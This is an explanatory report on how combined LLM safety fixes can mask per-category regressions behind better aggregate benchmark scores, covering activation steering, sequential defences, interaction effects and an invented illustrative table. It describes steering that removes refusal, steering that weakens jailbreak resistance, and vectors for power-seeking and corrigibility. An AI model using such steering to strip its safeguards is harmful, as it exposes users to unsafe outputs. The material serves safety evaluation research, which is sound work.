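# How combined safety fixes can hide losses behind a better overall score

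## What does it mean for a total to hide a loss?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers try to make these models safe, so that a model won't help plan an attack or give out a private person's home address. One intervention rarely covers every kind of harm, so developers apply several to the same model, such as retraining, written instructions, or a small repair after users find a gap. Two or more interventions form a bundle when they act on the same model and the developer judges the result as a whole. Each intervention is a component of the bundle.

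The judging usually happens on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark sorts its prompts into categories of harm, such as violence, privacy or self-harm, and scores each category separately. Often it also combines the category scores into a single number, the aggregate score.

The aggregate score can rise while one category gets worse. A regression is a fall in a category's score compared with the same model before the change. It may result from a side effect, which is a change that an intervention causes in a behaviour it was not aimed at. In a bundle, one component may offset the damage another does within a category, and averaging across categories may then hide any damage that remains.

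### The interventions

Activation steering changes a model while it runs by altering its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far. The trained parameters stay the same. To choose how to alter the activations, a researcher can run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The difference is a direction, d. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compares five steering methods that use such directions in one of two basic ways. Activation addition replaces an activation v with v + αd, where the size of α sets the strength of the change and its sign sets whether the change goes along d or against it. Directional ablation removes the part of v that lies along d. Unless the developer adds a condition, the change applies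 to every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the target. Siu and colleagues call the side effects "entanglement".

Fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves, by further training on chosen examples. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from what the developer wants. A developer with several goals has to fold several losses into one, typically as a weighted sum:

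L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

When training minimises a sum of losses, one term can grow as long as the others shrink by more in total. A trade-off between goals can therefore enter the model before any benchmark averages its scores. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the loss for a new defence to λ times a penalty on changes that push the model's activations back against an earlier defence. Most of the paper's experiments have no such joint objective and instead apply one defence, then a second to the resulting model, which is probably closer to how requirements reach a developer in practice.

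A safety patch is a small repair that a vendor issues between major releases. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, point out that vendors often release major versions only once or twice a year, leaving known gaps open in the meantime. Their patch is a prefix of 50 learned vectors, which the model processes before the user's text as if they were words. Training adjusts only the prefix, not the model's own parameters. It first makes the model imitate the answers of a safer reference model, then makes it favour those answers over its original ones. For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, the prefix adds 0.003% to the parameter count. A system prompt, the written instructions that a developer places before a conversation, goes in the same position but is made of ordinary words. For comparison, Arif and colleagues tried a bare instruction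 to generate safe responses, which reduced toxic output only slightly.

### How a benchmark arrives at its total

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a useful example because its scoring method is public. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 official test prompts in each. The system under test answers every prompt, and a panel of evaluator models marks each answer as violating the standard or not. A category's score is the percentage of its answers marked as violating, and the top-level score is the same percentage across all answers. The benchmark converts both kinds of score into grades from Poor to Excellent, most of which depend on a comparison with a reference system.

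The benchmark categorizes each answer by its prompt, not by what the answer contains. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt whose response contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. The benchmark counts that failure under defamation. A regression can therefore appear under a different category, and even a full list of category scores locates a loss only as accurately as the prompt categories match the harms in the responses.

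Pooling all the answers looks different from averaging the categories, but it is a weighted average. Let sᵢ be the defence success rate in category i, which is the share of harmful prompts to which the model responds safely. If nᵢ of the N prompts belong to category i, the overall share of safe answers is

T = (n₁/N)s₁ + (n₂/N)s₂ + … + (nₖ/N)sₖ.

Each category's weight in the total is its share of the prompts. On AILuminate, each category counts for one twelfth. On a benchmark with 600 fraud prompts and 50 self-harm prompts, fraud would count twelve times as much as self-harm, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

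The general form replaces nᵢ/N with any weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to one:

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

(Other summaries exist; *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), for one, set a system's overall grade by its worst category.) Now measure the model before and after an intervention, on the same prompts and with the same weights, and subtract. Writing Δ for "change in", the result is

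ΔT = w₁Δs₁ + w₂Δs₂ + … + wₖΔsₖ.

For any model and any intervention, the change in the total exactly equals the weighted sum of the category changes. A rise in T therefore means that the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses, but some categories may still have fallen. On a benchmark with twelve equally weighted categories, an 11-point fall in one leaves the total unchanged if each of the other eleven gains one point. The prompts and weights must also stay the same between the two measurements, because a change in the mix of prompts can move T even when no category score has changed.

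Economists have studied the same arithmetic in indices that rank countries on competitiveness or sustainability. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows that weights in a weighted sum work as exchange rates: the ratio of two weights fixes how many points on one variable make up for a point lost on another. People who set the weights tend to treat them as measures of importance instead. Munda and Nardo call this possibility of offsetting "compensability", and their example is an index in which economic growth can offset any amount of environmental destruction. Equal weights set the rate at one for one. A safety benchmark that averages its categories equally therefore lets a point gained on fraud fully offset a point lost on self-harm, however far the self-harm score has already fallen.

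Existing models differ in ways their totals hide. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) picked out three models whose overall rates of unsafe answers were between 18.6% and 20.9%. On suicide and self-harm, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe answers 20.1% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 13.0%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest rate of the three on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Category scores also hide differences, because each is itself an average over narrower kinds of harm and the same identity applies. The three models' rates for crime and violence were within 0.3 percentage points of one another, but their rates for animal welfare, a subcategory, were 8.3 points apart.

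Other benchmarks also show uneven safety within a single model. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% over ten domains. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none answered safely in most cases on privacy and impersonation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compares each model's overall mean in multi-turn conversations with its mean on the two risk mechanisms it handles worst. The median gap across 13 models is 0.73 scale points. GLM-4-9B has an overall mean of 0.61 but a mean of −0.85 on its two worst mechanisms. Some gap is expected because the two worst results always lie at or below the average, but the change from a positive to a negative score is more than an effect of that selection.

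All of these are differences between models or between categories at one point in time. They show that a good total can hide a bad score in one category, but not that an intervention caused the bad score. Showing that requires measuring the same model before and after the intervention.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented, but researchers who combined steering directions have published a table showing the same pattern. A model has defence success rates of 70, 75, 90 and 65 per cent in four equally weighted categories. The developer has two fixes, A and B, and tests the model with neither, with each alone and with both.

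| Category | Neither | A alone | B alone | A and B | Change with both | Sum of separate changes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 70 | 86 (+16) | 74 (+4) | 90 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Privacy | 75 | 67 (−8) | 87 (+12) | 79 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 90 | 86 (−4) | 86 (−4) | 76 | −14 | −8 | −6 |
| Fraud | 65 | 73 (+8) | 69 (+4) | 77 | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Mean | 75 | 78 (+3) | 79 (+4) | 80.5 | +5.5 | +7 | −1.5 |

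On the bottom row, the bundle is the best of the four options. It raises the mean from 75 to 80.5, which matches the 5.5-point gain given by the identity, (20 + 4 − 14 + 12) / 4 = 5.5.

**Masking across categories.** The self-harm score falls by 14 points while the mean rises by 5.5. The model used to mishandle 10 of every 100 self-harm prompts and now mishandles 24. The mean hides this loss because the gains on violence and fraud add up to at least twice as much. Checking only the weakest category would miss it too, because the lowest score rises from 65, for fraud, to 76, for self-harm, with both fixes in place. Self-harm could fall the furthest without being noticed because it started as the model's best category.

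**Compensation within a category.** Privacy goes from 75 to 79, and a developer who publishes every category score will list it among the improvements. But A alone lowers privacy by 8 points, and B hides this by raising it 12. If B is removed, privacy drops to 67, which is 8 points below the model with no fixes. Fixes do get removed, and a patch of the kind Arif and colleagues propose can be left off without retraining, because it is a separate file that the customer prepends to the input. Someone who removed B because it seemed redundant or slowed the model down could not tell from the published scores that privacy depended on it.

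Compensation, as used here, differs from Munda and Nardo's "compensability", which is a property of the formula that lets one category make up for another. Compensability allows what this report calls masking across categories. Compensation within a category happens in the model's behaviour, before any formula applies, so changing the weights does not affect it.

**Interaction.** A alone costs self-harm 4 points and B alone costs it 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, the bundle would cost 8. It costs 14. The interaction is the effect of the bundle minus the sum of its components' separate effects, and for two components that comes to

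I = (s_AB − s₀) − (s_A − s₀) − (s_B − s₀) = s_AB − s_A − s_B + s₀,

where s₀ is the score with neither fix, s_A and s_B are the scores with one, and s_AB is the score with both. Weisstein, in *Interaction Effect*, gives the same contrast for any two factors that are each either present or absent. For self-harm it is 76 − 86 − 86 + 90 = −6. In the other three categories it is zero. Privacy has strong compensation and no interaction, since +4 is exactly what −8 and +12 predict, and so neither pattern is evidence of the other.

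Researchers also use the term more loosely. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measure how a single defence shifts risks that it was not meant to address, and call such a shift a "cross-risk interaction". They found statistically significant shifts in 77.1% of 166 evaluations. This is considerable evidence of side effects, but it doesn't show whether two defences together do more harm than the two separately, because each test involved only one defence.

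Interaction in the strict sense also depends on the scale of measurement. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, define it as a failure of separate effects to combine additively, and warn that an interaction on one scale may disappear on another. They cite a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. Multiplying the two separate figures predicts 221, so on that scale each exposure appears to weaken the other's effect. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9, which the data could not rule out, so on that scale the two appear to act independently.

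We can apply the same check to the invented example. Each fix alone raises the failures on self-harm from 10 in a hundred to 14, a factor of 1.4. Two factors of 1.4 would give 19.6 failures, and the bundle has 24, so the excess is smaller than in percentage points but still present. For violence, the interaction is zero in points. In ratios, A cuts the failures from 30 to 14 and B cuts them from 30 to 26, which together predict about 12, while the bundle has 10, a small interaction in the favourable direction. Neither scale is the true one, but percentage points are practical here because the aggregate score is a weighted sum of points, so by the same identity its interaction is the weighted sum of the category interactions. The weighted sum of 0, 0, −6 and 0 is −1.5, which is the difference between the 7-point gain predicted from the separate tests and the actual gain of 5.5. On either scale,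 an interaction shows only that the effects don't combine as predicted, and Berrington de González and Cox caution that a statistical interaction need not imply any underlying mechanism. Two fixes might disturb the same activations, or they might each use up a safety margin that could absorb one fix but not both.

### Changing the weights

Suppose now that the developer doesn't regard the four categories as equal. The product serves teenagers, say, and self-harm ought to count for more. Give self-harm a weight of w and let the other three categories share the rest equally. The other three gain 12 points on average under the bundle and self-harm loses 14, so

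ΔT = 12(1 − w) − 14w = 12 − 26w.

The same calculation for each fix alone fills in the rest of this table of changes in the total.

| Weight on self-harm | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (equal weights) | +3.0 | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| 40% | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +0.7 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Above a weight of about 35%, B by itself beats the bundle. Above about 46%, the bundle is worse than no fix at all. In Munda and Nardo's terms, the bundle is an improvement for anyone who would accept fewer than about 2.6 points gained elsewhere for each point lost on self-harm, and a deterioration for anyone who would require more. People can reasonably disagree about that rate, which is a judgement about harms to different people. Using an equal-weight average means making that judgement without stating it.

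Reweighting is a limited remedy, though. A heavier weight on self-harm exposes this loss because someone already suspected a problem there. If the regression had been in fraud, the same weights would have hidden it more than equal weights would.

### What it takes to see each pattern

Masking across categories is the easiest kind to detect, because it requires only category scores for the model before and after the change, on the same prompts. In the invented table, the first and fourth columns of scores are enough to find the 14-point drop in self-harm, but not to identify which fix caused it.

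Detecting compensation or interaction requires testing each component alone. The two outer columns show only that privacy rose by 4. The same rise would appear if A lowered privacy by 8 and B raised it by 12, if each raised it by 2, or if A raised it by 4 and B had no effect. Anyone who has only the bundle's scores and says that one fix is making up for another's loss is making an inference, however plausible. A full set of tests for two components has four configurations: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. Ablation, which means removing one component and measuring again, gives the same results here, because the bundle without B is A alone. The number of configurations doubles with each further component, to 8 for three and 32 for five, which partly explains why complete sets of results are scarce.

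The experiments by Meng and colleagues on defences applied in sequence show that scoring a model only before and after the whole sequence can miss a loss along the way. In one run, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer safe answers, then applied a second procedure to make it forget private data. The model gave harmful answers to 46.7% of the harmful test prompts after the first step and 51.0% after the second, while the privacy measure improved. The second step had undone about 23% of the first step's safety gain, which implies that the original model's rate was near 65%. A comparison of the original and final models would therefore show better safety and better privacy, and the partial loss is visible only because the researchers also scored the model between the two steps. In 57 of their 144 ordered pairs, the later defence likewise reduced its own target risk while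 weakening the earlier protection. They trained each pair only once, so the 57 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in repeated runs.

That intermediate score measures the second defence's effect on a model that already has the first. The interaction formula also needs the second defence's effect on the original model, which has to be measured separately. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) applied pairs of interventions, including edits to a model's factual knowledge and the removal of hazardous knowledge, in both orders, and found that the order often changed how well they worked. When components alter the parameters one after the other, "A and B" can therefore refer to two different models, each with its own interaction.

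Tests of the components also have to keep their category scores. A developer who tested A, B and the bundle but recorded only the means would see gains of 3, 4 and 5.5 points, and could work out that 1.5 points were missing, but not in which category. If the two fixes together had gained 6 points more than expected on fraud, the mean would have been the expected 82, and the developer could not have detected the extra 6 points lost on self-harm from the means, even after testing every component.

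## What else changes when a model is steered in one direction?

Steering is a convenient place to start looking for side effects because a researcher can switch a direction on and off while keeping the rest of the model the same. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between the scores with and without steering comes from the steering.

### Computing and applying a direction

The direction d described earlier is a difference of means. Writing μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average activations over the two contrasting sets of prompts,

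d = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Dividing d by its length gives d*, which points the same way and has length one. The subtraction cancels what the harmful and harmless prompts share, such as ordinary grammar, but keeps any accidental difference between them. If the harmful prompts happen to be more technical, d will partly represent technical language.

Activation addition moves every activation v by the same amount, αd*.

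Projection, the operation behind directional ablation, measures how much of d* the activation contains, as the dot product v · d*, and subtracts exactly that much:

v′ = v − (v · d*)d*.

A variant adds back (μ⁻ · d*)d*, which sets the component to its average over the second set of prompts instead of to zero.

Either operation can also change a behaviour that nobody intended to change. Suppose that later layers detect some other behaviour through a weighted sum of the activations, r · v, where r is a fixed list of weights. Addition changes that sum by α(r · d*), whatever the prompt. Projection changes it by −(v · d*)(r · d*), which is large for prompts whose activations have a large component along d* and zero for prompts whose activations have none. Neither operation changes the sum if r is at right angles to d*, but at any other angle the second behaviour can shift along with the first.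 This is only a first approximation, because real models are not linear from one layer to the next.

Researchers usually compute candidate directions at many layers and choose among them by testing. Siu and colleagues discarded any candidate that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount, then kept the one that worked best on the target behaviour. The first step guards against general disruption, but neither step tests the other safety categories, so the chosen direction can still make the model worse in those.

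### Side effects across nine kinds of safety

Siu and colleagues' benchmark covers 18 datasets in nine categories, which it calls "perspectives". These include refusal of harmful requests, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). The three main models are Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the five steering methods use a difference of means, which DIM applies by projection, ACE by a variant of projection, and CAA by addition. Of the other two, PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

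Most of the experiments steered towards less bias or less hallucination. Another set removed the model's tendency to refuse, which is an attack on safety rather than a fix. Siu and colleagues included these experiments to measure how easily steering can break a model's safeguards and what else changes when it does.

Two formulas summarise each experiment. Write y for the score on a dataset before steering and y′ for the score after, both between 0 and 1. Then

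Effectiveness = the mean, over the target datasets, of (y′ − y) / (1 − y),

Entanglement = the square root of the mean, over all the other datasets, of (y′ − y)².

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in score, so gains and losses don't cancel as they would in an ordinary average. If steering raises one category by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the mean change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Squaring also gives extra weight to concentrated damage. A 20-point fall on one of four datasets, with no change on the others, gives an entanglement of 10, while a 5-point fall on all four gives 5.

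The cost of squaring is that it discards the sign. A direction that improved every other category by 10 points would have the same entanglement as one that worsened them all by 10. Siu and colleagues therefore also split the squared changes into a harmful and a beneficial part, which add up exactly:

Entanglement² = Harm² + Benefit².

They left political views out of this breakdown because a shift left or right is neither a gain nor a loss in safety. Of the remaining 990 changes outside the target category, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 52% of the count but 84.3% of the squared entanglement, because they tended to be larger. The next table gives part of the breakdown in percentage points, with harm before the slash and benefit after it.

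| What the steering did | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Honesty and factuality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed refusal | 12.9 / 1.5 | 9.3 / 2.7 | 3.6 / 5.5 | 0.9 / 0.2 |
| Reduced hallucination | 3.4 / 2.6 | 6.5 / 2.2 | 2.4 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 0.3 |
| Reduced bias | 3.0 / 2.1 | 3.3 / 0.9 | 2.7 / 1.5 | 0.8 / 0.3 |

Experiments on removing refusal, which is an attack rather than a safety fix, dominate the 84.3% figure. When the values in the full breakdown are squared and added, these experiments contribute about 72% of the total, and their effect on social behaviours alone contributes more than a third. Without them, the harmful share is about 79%. The side effects of steering against bias and hallucination are therefore much smaller than the headline results suggest, but they are still mostly harmful.

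Siu and colleagues call the social behaviours the most vulnerable category, with scores falling by up to 76%. Removing refusal caused the largest losses, making models more sycophantic and more inclined to foster a false friendship with the user. These scores are also among the less certain ones, because each social behaviour has about 110 test prompts and the model that judged the answers agrees only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Siu and colleagues therefore advise reading the results as trends.

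Some of the clearest trade-offs between safety goals occur within a single category. The bias score covers both implicit bias, where a model relies on stereotypes to answer a multiple-choice question, and explicit bias, where it agrees with an openly toxic statement about a group. On Qwen-2.5-7B, steering that reduced implicit bias could make explicit bias worse, and averaging the two into one score could hide the loss. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards better moral judgement, two of the methods also made it contradict a supplied text less often, while both kinds of bias got worse and unsupported factual claims became more common.

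Averaging over models can also hide changes. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Side effects also vary by method. On Llama-3.1-8B, PCA and CAA both reduced unsupported factual claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while CAA increased them. A developer therefore can't assume that steering against hallucination will have the same side effects with a different model or method.

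Siu and colleagues describe these results without claiming to know what causes them. Their hypothesis is superposition, the idea that a model packs more concepts into its activations than there are dimensions to hold them separately, so that moving one concept disturbs others. Establishing this would require isolating the shared components behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering direction acts on them. The tests were also limited to English prompts and to immediate answers of at most 64 word fragments, with no room for the models to reason first.

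### Measuring every pair of behaviours

Siu and colleagues steered towards a handful of goals. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, from concision and empathy to the detection of harmful intent, and measured how steering each one affects all the others. They produced a matrix each for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a row for every behaviour steered and a column for every behaviour scored.

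To fill a row, they steered the model at five strengths and generated four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts. A separate judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt p they then fitted a straight line through the 20 scores. If α is the steering strength, ᾱ its average and s the score for behaviour j, the slope of that line when steering behaviour i is

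βᵢⱼₚ = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)².

The cell Mᵢⱼ is the average of these slopes over the prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the usable range of strengths gives the total change in score across that range. A complete matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers per model.

Only 47 to 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and Ong and colleagues counted side effects only for those. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the thousands of pairs tested. That comes to 22 to 33 side effects per direction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so a generic disturbance of the activations doesn't explain the pattern.

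Ong and colleagues' matrices are good evidence that steering one behaviour changes others, but much weaker evidence about how often steering makes a model less safe. The researchers did not count regressions, and most of the 67 behaviours have no good or bad direction. Many of the effects are also versions of the same one. A single pattern, from elaborate answers with examples and explanations to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. About half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when that pattern is removed.

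Steering towards A often affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. When both effects are significant, they have opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The linear sketch above allows for this because the effect of A on B depends on the angle between A's steering direction and the weights that detect B, while the effect of B on A depends on a different direction and different weights.

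Because of this asymmetry, cosine similarity is an unreliable way to predict whether two steering interventions will interfere, though researchers often treat a low value as a sign that they won't. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict cases where steering toward one behaviour increases a second, but steering toward the second reduces the first. In tests on behaviours held out from the fit, the best of several versions of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

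Ong and colleagues forecast the effects of steering with a method that separates steering from detection. For each behaviour, they train a linear probe r to estimate the judge's score from the activations. They also train a linear map W to estimate how activations change between the layer where steering happens and a later one. Training uses only ordinary answers, about 1,300 to 2,000 per model. The predicted effect of a steering direction v is Wv · r. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

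The forecast is much better at predicting the sign of a side effect than its size. Picking the behaviours that tend to move under any steering identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. For a new direction, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, while measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The forecast gets the sign wrong for roughly a quarter to a third of even the effects it flags, so it may be good enough to decide what to test first but can't replace the test.

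All the scores depend on an AI judge. A second judge from another model family ranked a subset of the answers very similarly, but a human rater matched the first judge closely on only four of 15 behaviours. One of the four was detecting harmful intent.

### Losses that ordinary safety tests miss

A category score can also look stable because the test prompts are too easy. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering models to reduce overrefusal, which means rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer might reasonably want this fix, but it could also make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

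They checked for side effects at three levels. "General specificity" is whether the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability. "Control specificity" is whether it keeps the most closely related behaviour, in this case refusing plainly harmful requests. "Robust specificity" is whether it still refuses those requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They tested five methods on four models and included examples of correct refusal when training the directions, so that steering would preserve it. In the table, 100 is a perfect safety score and the ranges cover the five methods.

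| Model | Plain harmful requests, before | Change after steering | With jailbreaks, before | Change after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Gemma-2-2B, every method raised the safety score on plain harmful requests by 4 points but lowered it under jailbreaks by at least 10. A developer who tested only plain requests would record better safety and less overrefusal. The loss under jailbreaks comes from a single component and is in safety, the category the developer was trying to protect.

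Goyal and Daumé III offer a partial explanation. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations for disguised harmful requests were close to those for harmless ones, so a direction that encourages answers to harmless requests would also encourage answers to the disguised ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations at one layer, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it.

Steering can change a model's safety even when the target behaviour doesn't involve refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited directions computed with CAA for a range of behaviours. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer (one minus the defence success rate). Depending on the behaviour, steering raised this rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. They attribute these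 changes to overlap between the steering directions and the part of the activations involved in refusal.

Ong and colleagues found little evidence that this overlap is a useful predictor. In three versions of the check on Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05. The two findings may be compatible, because Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues scored answers to ordinary and borderline prompts. Goyal and Daumé III showed that results from those two kinds of test can differ widely. Overlap could also cause some losses and still be a poor predictor in general. In either case, a low similarity score is weak evidence that a direction is safe.

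### Reducing the side effects

The simplest precaution is to filter out steering directions that disturb the model's output on ordinary text. When Siu and colleagues removed this filter, steering became more effective at reducing hallucination and at suppressing refusal, but entanglement, meaning changes in behaviors the steering didn't target, often more than doubled.

They also tried conditional steering, which applies the direction only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. This should protect unrelated prompts. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only minor entanglement. For bias, it performed poorly because the bias test questions look so much like ordinary instructions that the condition could not separate them, so steering was applied to the wrong prompts. Conditional steering also can't prevent damage on the prompts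 where it is applied. When the researchers used it to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's contradictions of a supplied text, the model still became more willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgement.

Other researchers change the direction itself. *OPIUM* (2026) optimises a vector to match the steered model's behaviour on prompts where steering helps and a safer reference model's on prompts where it does harm. The procedure has to run again for every new intervention, and it can fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are hard to tell apart. For example, a model steered to answer in another language should also refuse in that language, but a reference model that refuses in English pulls the vector back towards English.

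Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the model being steered rather than the steering method. They replace the computation in one layer with a substitute trained to respond to steering towards the target, keep responding to harmful requests as the original model would, and behave like the original when steering is off. When they steered towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, one steering method had an attack success rate of 42.5% on the original Gemma-3-4B and 14.4% with the substitute, measured on three sets of harmful requests not used in training. For Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 35.0% and 12.9%. Corrigibility hardly changed on the smaller model and improved on the larger one, though with another steering method the loss in corrigibility varied between models.

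The most detailed evidence that a side effect can be separated from the intended effect comes from Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They look for a single direction u, of length one, that carries the damage to safety within a steering vector v, and they subtract it:

v* = v − (u · v)u.

This is the projection formula again, applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. An optimiser chooses u to bring refusal of harmful requests back to at least its original level, under two constraints. The intended effect must stay close to that of the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests must not rise. (Li and Kasneci call their method CAST, which is confusingly also the name of the conditional steering method that Siu and colleagues used.)

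They tested steering towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven attack conditions. The table gives the mean attack success rate in per cent, with the worst combination in brackets.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Vector without the known refusal direction | Vector without the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
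| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The third column shows results for the obvious remedy, removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector so that steering no longer moves the model along that direction. This helped only a little on two of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean improved slightly but the worst case did not change. The earlier audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, also found that this remedy did not fully restore safety. The learned direction worked far better, including against three attacks that Li and Kasneci had kept out of the training. With it, both steered Qwen models were safer on average than they were without steering, though Llama-3.1-8B still had a small loss in safety.

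The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effects. On average, they had 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama-3.1-8B and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. The rate of false refusals on harmless requests that sound dangerous was sometimes higher than with the original vectors, by up to 4.2 percentage points, but it was never more than 3.2 points above the rate without steering.

Li and Kasneci describe the safety cost as separable, but their own tests suggest that the separation depends on the constraints. They repeated the optimisation for corrigibility on Llama-3.1-8B with one or both constraints removed. With both in place, the attack success rate was 1.6 points above the unsteered model's, and false refusals were 1.8 points below. Without the limit on false refusals, attack success was only 0.2 points above the unsteered level, but false refusals were 13.2 points above it.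 Without either constraint, attack success was 0.7 points below the unsteered level, but false refusals were 50.4 points above it and the model was less corrigible than before steering. Anyone judging by attack success alone would release this last vector, because it had the best result in these tests. The two constraints prevented these losses in false refusals and corrigibility, but the optimisation has no similar safeguard against worse bias, hallucination or sycophancy.

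## What happens when several steering directions are combined?

A direction aimed at one harm often changes how a model handles others, and no single direction reliably covers every harm. A developer might therefore compute one direction for each harm and apply several at once, as components of a bundle. The directions may interfere with one another inside the model.

### The geometry of a sum

Take two directions d₁ and d₂, each of length one, with cosine similarity c = d₁ · d₂. Adding both moves the activation by d₁ + d₂, and the part of that movement that lies along d₁ is

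(d₁ + d₂) · d₁ = 1 + c.

The movement along d₂ is the same. When the vectors are at right angles, c is 0 and each target gets the full push from its own vector. At c = −0.5 each target gets half that push, and at c = −1 the vectors cancel. When c is positive, each target gets more than the full push, so a strength tuned for one vector alone is too large.

With unequal strengths α₁ and α₂, the pushes are α₁ + α₂c and α₂ + α₁c. If α₁ = 2, α₂ = 1 and c = −0.5, the pushes are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 − 1 = 0, so the stronger vector cancels the weaker one's intended push.

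Averaging weakens the push even when the directions don't conflict. If n unit vectors are all at right angles, each contributes (1/n)² to the squared length of their mean. The total is 1/n, so the mean has length 1/√n, and its push along each target is only 1/n. Nine such vectors give a mean one third as long as any of them, with one ninth of the original push on each target. Scaling the mean back up to length one raises each push to 1/√n, here a third. If every pair has the same cosine c, the push from the plain mean is

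(1 + (n − 1)c) / n,

which for nine vectors with c = 0.5 is 5/9. Averaging therefore suits directions that mostly agree.

These formulas describe movement along the steering directions, not changes in behaviour. In the linear approximation used earlier, a later layer detects a behaviour through a weighted sum r · v. Adding both directions changes that sum by r · d₁ + r · d₂, the total of their separate effects, whatever the value of c. So two directions at right angles can still damage the same third behaviour. If r has a cosine of −0.7 with each, adding both lowers the sum by 1.4.

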